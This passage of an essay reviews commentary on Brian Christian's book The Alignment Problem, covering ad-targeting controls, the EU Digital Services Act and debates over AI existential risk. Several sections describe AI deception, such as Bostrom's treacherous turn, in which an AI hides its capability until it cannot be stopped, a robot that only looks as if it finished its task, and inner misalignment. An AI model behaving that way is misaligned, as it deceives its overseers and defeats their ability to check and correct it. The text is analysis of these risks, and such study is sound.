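His example is awkward for his argument, because Facebook stood to earn money by listening to him and still didn't, so better technology alone might not have helped. A more accurate model of what a recovering alcoholic will click on could also make that person's adverts worse for them.

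Facebook offered a "See less" button for certain advertising topics, which Castleman and Korolova tested with 201 users in *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024). They assigned each user to parenting or weight control and asked a random half to press the button for that topic. Users who had seen no adverts on their topic also visited relevant advertisers' websites, to imitate someone who keeps browsing the subject. Over about two weeks, the share of weight-control adverts rose from 3% to 16% among users who didn't press the button and from 4% to 11% among those who did. The share of parenting adverts rose from 13% to 19% without the button and fell from 16% to 14% with it.

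Both comparisons favour the button, but neither difference was statistically significant. Each person supplied at most 22 adverts, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and it did not test alcohol adverts. Among people who pressed the button to see fewer parenting adverts, it worked less well for women aged 25 to 45 than for others, which suggests it may be weakest for the people Facebook considers the best targets.

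Castleman and Korolova suspect that the cause is the move to AI targeting by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The button was designed for a system in which advertisers chose interests from a list, so users could block those interests. With the newer tools, advertisers need not name any interest, because the AI finds likely customers from their past behaviour. Facebook's explanations of why a user was seeing an advert had the same weakness. For 67% of adverts for local businesses and services, they gave only generic reasons, such as being an adult in the United States. This supports McCluskey's point that the patterns are hard to present to users, but it counts against his hope that better AI would solve the problem, since AI targeting seems to have made the existing control less useful.

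Instagram has since built something much closer to Christian's proposal, at least for videos and posts. *Your Algorithm* shows users an AI-written summary of the topics that influence their recommendations and lets them type in what they want to see more or less of. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, since updated), the feature began with short videos in the United States in December 2025 and covered the whole app worldwide, in English, by June 2026. In *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, Engadget's reporter was surprised by how quickly the recommendations changed, although the system labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. Social Media Today (2026) predicted that people wouldn't use the feature.

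So a company can let users influence a complicated model without simplifying it, because AI can translate between the users and the model. A legal right to see and change the model now looks less likely to mean the cumbersome interface McCluskey feared. He can fairly point out that better AI made this possible. But a list of topics is a summary of the model, and users can't tell how much it leaves out. Engadget noted that they also can't use it to ask for fewer adverts, so it wouldn't help the alcoholic, or McCluskey with his eggs.

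The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and the largest platforms must offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The Act is weaker than Christian's proposal, since people can reject the personal model but have no general right under the Act to inspect and correct it. It also avoids McCluskey's objection, because anyone who likes the complicated system can keep it.

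For adverts, the Act includes something like the targeted rule he preferred. Platforms may not target people by profiling them with sensitive data, including health data. That would protect a recovering alcoholic from an advertiser using a record of addiction treatment, but it probably wouldn't stop a system that had only detected an interest in beer. A simpler rule would be enough for that case. If a user asks not to see alcohol adverts, the platform must not show any, whatever its model predicts. Facebook could comply without explaining or simplifying its model, by checking each advert just before showing it.

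## How seriously the book takes existential risk

McCluskey exempts Christian from his complaint that most writers on present-day AI faults "miss the scale of catastrophe". He thinks Christian describes near-term problems in a way that nudges readers to wonder whether today's mistakes are the tip of an iceberg. But McCluskey couldn't tell how serious Christian thinks the larger threat is. He presumed Christian considered it serious enough to write a book about, and wasn't sure Christian had any opinion beyond that.

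McCluskey writes that most of the book "carefully avoids alarmist or emotional tones", which sounds more like praise than criticism. He doesn't accuse Christian of understating or overstating the danger.

The only passage McCluskey quotes on the subject reports the views of other people, "a growing chorus within the AI community" who believe that, without enough care, "this is literally how the world will end". The quotation starts too late to show what "this" refers to. It ends with the humans having lost the game "for today at least", so Christian seems to be describing an actual game, and "this" is probably how the players lost it.

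### What Christian put in the book

In the introduction, which SuperSummary quotes, Christian compares people who use machine learning to the sorcerer's apprentice, who conjures a force that obeys him completely and then scrambles to stop it because his instructions were incomplete. He calls the possible result a "catastrophic divergence" and ranks preventing it among the most urgent questions in computer science. He gives no probability there and doesn't say whether "catastrophic" includes extinction.

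In a conversation with Christian, the philosopher Will MacAskill says that one can think of having the wrong moral view as an existential risk, even if nobody dies. He points out that two very similar moral theories can disagree completely about what to do with the universe. If one says that simulated minds are as good as flesh-and-blood humans and the other says they are worthless, a future full of simulated minds is either wonderful or a total waste. In a passage on Goodreads' *The Alignment Problem Quotes*, Christian suggests that it might be well worth taking a million years to get this right, and MacAskill agrees.

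Christian is more cheerful in his conclusion, where he writes that "the fire alarms have been pulled, and first responders are on the scene" and calls the project of alignment "tantalizingly and powerfully hopeful". Some of the publicity was blunter about the risks. In *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning*, a notice from Christian's old university, Polhemus (2020) asked what "ethical and even existential risks" arise when AI systems behave in unexpected ways.

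### What Christian thinks

Less than six weeks before McCluskey's review, Christian told Wiblin and Harris why he had kept his opinions out of the book. He had tried to avoid the debate over whether AI is dangerous and tell a series of stories instead, because he preferred to persuade people "by osmosis". McCluskey was right about the nudging, which Christian intended. He put the present-day problems first to ease in people who had never thought about AI safety. Once readers accept that a program trained on the wrong data can put someone in jail, he can gently shift their attention to the future, where "that sort of thing but worse" is coming.

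The approach depends on Christian's view that fairness research and long-term safety research are one project. His best example in the interview is the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a street. As Christian understood it, the training data contained no jaywalkers. The car's software switched between "cyclist" and "pedestrian" tens of times a second, and each time it recalculated her likely path from scratch. Christian compares this with photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. He thinks both systems failed because their training data included too few examples of such people, or none. He also sees the crash as a reason to build machines that detect their own uncertainty, since a human driver whose guess kept changing like that would have braked.

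Wiblin then asked how worried Christian was compared with the median AI researcher, a question McCluskey couldn't answer. Christian gave no number but called himself "cautiously optimistic". He said he was an optimistic person and found it hard to separate this from his assessment of the evidence, but he thought a lot of the evidence was encouraging. The field had grown quickly since 2016, and some of its long shots had worked. For example, researchers had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two attempts looked more like one, a method they hadn't expected to succeed. Christian's main worry was whether companies and governments would keep funding safety research once there were products to sell.

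Wiblin tried again and asked how bad the outcomes could be if safety research didn't keep up. Christian didn't answer the question and talked about misuse of language models. He said OpenAI could cut off anyone who used GPT-3 maliciously, and he was surprised that he hadn't seen widespread abuse of its predecessor, GPT-2. McCluskey would have learned little about the size of the risk from the interview.

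McCluskey would have learned more from Christian's disagreements. Christian rejected three views that Wiblin associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI: that AI may improve very suddenly, that nobody can make current methods safe as they become more powerful, and that superhuman AI would transform the world very quickly. He expected gradual progress from familiar methods. But because the stakes were so high, he still wanted several hundred people working on the scenarios that worried MIRI, which then had 20 or 30 staff. He also disagreed with sceptics who thought powerful AI was too distant to worry about. If they were right, he said, society would have wasted a few tens of millions of dollars on an insurance policy.

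That is a fairly clear position: catastrophe is unlikely enough for optimism, and bad enough that people should spend much more on preventing it.

Christian's pessimism extended beyond AI. He regarded climate change and inequality as alignment problems, because societies chose targets such as profit or GDP that leave out much of what people care about, and then pursued them too well. If humanity has handled those problems badly, he saw little reason to expect better with AI. Wiblin objected that people have long known that profit is an imperfect target, and that climate change persists because some groups benefit from it or won't cooperate. Christian conceded the point and said the same conflicts would probably affect advanced AI. He had planned a tenth chapter on how to satisfy people who want different things, but the book was already 18 months overdue.

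Deception is a more serious omission for an introduction to existential risk. Bostrom warned of a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI hides how capable it is until nobody can interfere with it. Wiblin noticed that Christian mentions this idea only a few times, and briefly. Christian replied that he was more worried, for the time being, about systems that say whatever works, regardless of whether it's true. He gave the example of a robot that was supposed to move an object to a certain place but moved it to where it only looked right from the camera's angle. The robot had no plan to fool anyone, since nobody had given it examples that distinguished being in the right place from looking that way. Christian did expect deception eventually, after "a long slog" through simpler failures. Developers can also check for deception in a way that doesn't work on people, by asking a model a question, returning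 it to its earlier state, asking something else, and looking for contradictions.

Christian has since moved closer to AI research and policy. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Brian Christian* lists affiliations with a laboratory at Oxford, an AI policy group in Princeton and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. People with very different estimates of the danger work in such places, so his affiliations are weak evidence of his own estimate.

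### Two readers who already knew the arguments

Rohin Shah really enjoyed the book, mostly because Christian tells the stories of how people came up with their ideas. He compared it to a well-organised literature survey that is also fun to read. He thought the last part addressed alignment directly. In the part on rewards, he said the connections to long-term worries "aren't always explicit", though a knowledgeable reader can make them.

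One of his examples is a simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman, in which simple creatures ate, reproduced and avoided predators. Each creature inherited a reward function, with small mutations, and learned over its life to maximize its reward. Those that enjoyed being near trees survived, because they could hide there. But as they aged, they got better at staying near trees, until they never left and starved. They had already reproduced by then, so evolution didn't correct the problem.

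A specialist like Shah recognises this as *inner misalignment*. Evolution selected for survival, but the creatures wanted trees, and nobody could see the difference until the creatures became good at getting what they wanted. Similarly, an AI might learn a goal that only resembles the one its developers trained it for, and behave well until it is capable enough for the difference to matter. This is about as good an argument for the hidden part of the iceberg as a story can be. But McCluskey was recommending the book to newcomers, who may well remember it as a funny story about trees.

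The other reader, a LessWrong writer called lsusr, started out hostile for nearly the opposite reason to McCluskey's. In the comments on *[Book Review] “The Alignment Problem” by Brian Christian*, lsusr complains of repeatedly hearing the same shaky argument. In this argument, machine learning will soon surpass humans, a powerful enough system will try to optimise the whole world, and such a system could easily turn the universe into paperclips by accident, so research must stop until philosophers and mathematicians have solved alignment. lsusr rejects the second step, because a machine could be superintelligent without trying to optimise the world.

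lsusr expected vague talk about catastrophe and searched the book for mistakes, but repeatedly found that Christian dealt with each apparent omission a few pages later. "Through gritted teeth", lsusr called it a fantastic book in all respects. It was full of ideas that had passed practical tests. McCluskey had feared that the book would say too little about catastrophe, and lsusr that it would say too much, but Christian won over both of them. He didn't change lsusr's mind about the argument for doom, though, and a book that endorsed that argument might not have won lsusr over.

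### McCluskey's fire alarm

Eight months after the review, McCluskey used Christian as a benchmark for concern about AI. In *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios* (2021), he considered what might warn the world that AI was about to surpass humans and that this was risky. He defined a fire alarm, roughly, as something that makes 90% of AI researchers "sound more worried than Brian Christian currently sounds". This was about tone, so he didn't need to know what Christian really thought. The definition suggests that the field seemed calm to him in 2021, if so many researchers would need an alarm before they sounded more worried than Christian, whose book he had praised for not being alarmist.

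He gave each of his scenarios a probability, and cheerfully admitted that he had made the numbers up and wouldn't defend them. They include:

| Event | Chance that it raises a valid alarm |
|---|---|
| AI assistants or employees conspicuously harm or manipulate people | 30% |
| Investors put billions of dollars into brand-new AI companies | 20% |
| AI companies spend something like $100 billion on compute in a year | 20% |
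| New leaders of the field keep voicing at least as much concern as their predecessors | 15% |
| Malware that rewrites itself does more damage than its makers intended | 10% |
| Military leaders decide that human-level AI is five to ten years away | 8% |

The scenarios can overlap. McCluskey would have preferred no alarm to the military one, because that one would start an arms race. He also imagined alarms that fail, such as major malware disasters that people would blame on the humans responsible rather than on AI. He gave this a 60% chance.

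He later became more hopeful about warnings. In *IABIED* (2025), he put the chance that a fire alarm would significantly change AI policy at better than 50%, but said it would be more like 5% if he shared MIRI's expectation of how suddenly AI would improve. In *Plan A, by AI-2040* (July 2026), he thought the world was approximately on track for alarms strong enough to scare governments into an agreement, though he had little confidence in this prediction.

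### How worried McCluskey is

McCluskey's review of Christian gives no probability of catastrophe either. He gave one in January 2025, in his review of Darren McKee's *Uncontrollable* on Bayesian Investor Blog. McKee's book prompted him to reconsider alignment in light of recent evidence about how AIs work. He lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction this century from 15% to 12% and raised his estimate for a safe but disappointing future to 10%.

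Eight months later McCluskey reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares told Mounk on the podcast The Good Fight that he meant the title literally. If anyone builds an AI better than the best human at every mental task, he said, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth dies. McCluskey called Part 1 essential reading for anyone who isn't at least mildly worried about AI, but thought Yudkowsky and Soares too confidently dismissed some strategies for making AI safe.

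Much of McCluskey's disagreement with MIRI is about how fast AI will improve. In *IABIED*, he wrote that an AI could almost certainly conquer humanity if it became godlike within days of reaching human level. If it took a decade to become clearly but not dramatically smarter than any human, it probably couldn't, because people would have used other AIs to build defences. McCluskey expected something in between and thought it would be a close call. He is therefore more worried than Christian sounded in 2021, although both reject MIRI's confidence that AI will improve suddenly.

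He also objected to Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of AI safety researchers to alchemists, who were bound to fail because they knew nothing of nuclear physics. He thought the problem was more like building an army that won't stage a coup. Everyone knows why soldiers might disobey, and plenty of tests suggest they usually won't, but it's hard to verify that they will obey in an untested situation. He was maybe 75% confident that researchers already had the ideas needed to reach moderately superhuman AI safely, and thought the hard part was telling the good ideas from the bad.

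A 12% chance of extinction is still enormous, and McCluskey's policy views reflect that. In *Plan A, by AI-2040*, he largely endorsed a proposal for international agreements to slow AI down, including a near-total pause in the growth of its cognitive abilities around 2035, when it would match top human experts at almost everything. The plan would hand control to AIs around 2040, once people are pretty sure the AIs have human interests at heart. It relies heavily on lie detectors that work on AIs, which McCluskey gave about a 70% chance of arriving in time. Deception is therefore much more central to this plan than it was to Christian's book. He had many smaller doubts, including whether governments could suppress secret projects and how the United States and China would agree on a limit for robots.

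### A calm book or an alarming one

lsusr is decent evidence for Christian's approach, and so is an endorsement from the other side of the debate. The web page for Christian's book quotes James Barrat, whose own book on AI has the title *Our Final Invention*, as saying there is no better book on the issues of governing AI safely. Christian also told Wiblin and Harris that the field could retire thought experiments like the one about paperclips, because there were now so many real catastrophes to point to. Real cases are easier to check, and a newcomer who doubts the conclusion will still have learned something true.

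McCluskey makes another argument for calm in his Bayesian Investor Blog review of Yudkowsky and Soares, although he recommends their alarming book. He writes that the news media exaggerate ordinary storms so much that people struggle to take accurate warnings seriously when a hurricane like Katrina comes. He admits that he was complacent about COVID after a century of pandemics that did less harm to the United States than alarmists had predicted. Newcomers can't easily tell which of an author's confident claims are weak, and if a weak one fails, they may dismiss the others too.

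Readers can miss the point of a calm book. If McCluskey, who had followed AI for decades, couldn't work out how dangerous Christian thought it was, a newcomer has little chance. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that people who aren't worried about AI wouldn't read his book anyway, so he didn't have to spend much time persuading them. McCluskey considers Part 1 of the alarming book essential for those people. He thought its value didn't depend much on its weaker arguments, because an honest report of what experts at AI companies believe would be alarming enough. He doubted that it would directly change many voters' minds. But a surprising number of national security professionals had endorsed it after keeping quiet on the subject, and he hoped it would show other worried people that they could speak up without seeming weird.

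In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies review part 2*, a blogger mocks some of the arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's book but concedes that the book changed his mind. He now agrees that superintelligent AI is an existential threat because nobody knows how to align it. By contrast, lsusr admired nearly everything in Christian's book and still doubted the usual case for doom. Two readers don't prove much, but the difference is what one would expect, since Christian teaches people more about the problem while Yudkowsky and Soares are better at making them worry about it.

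By 2025, McCluskey's favourite introduction was McKee's, which was somewhere between the two. McKee is openly worried and says superintelligence may be ten years away, or perhaps thirty. McCluskey thought McKee's overconfidence made the book maybe 10% less valuable than an ideal one. He also thought McKee didn't quite explain how misalignment leads to extinction. If he had relied on McKee alone, he wrote, he would have expected a safe, mediocre life like that of the humans in *WALL-E*, and wondered why so many experts were talking about everyone dying.
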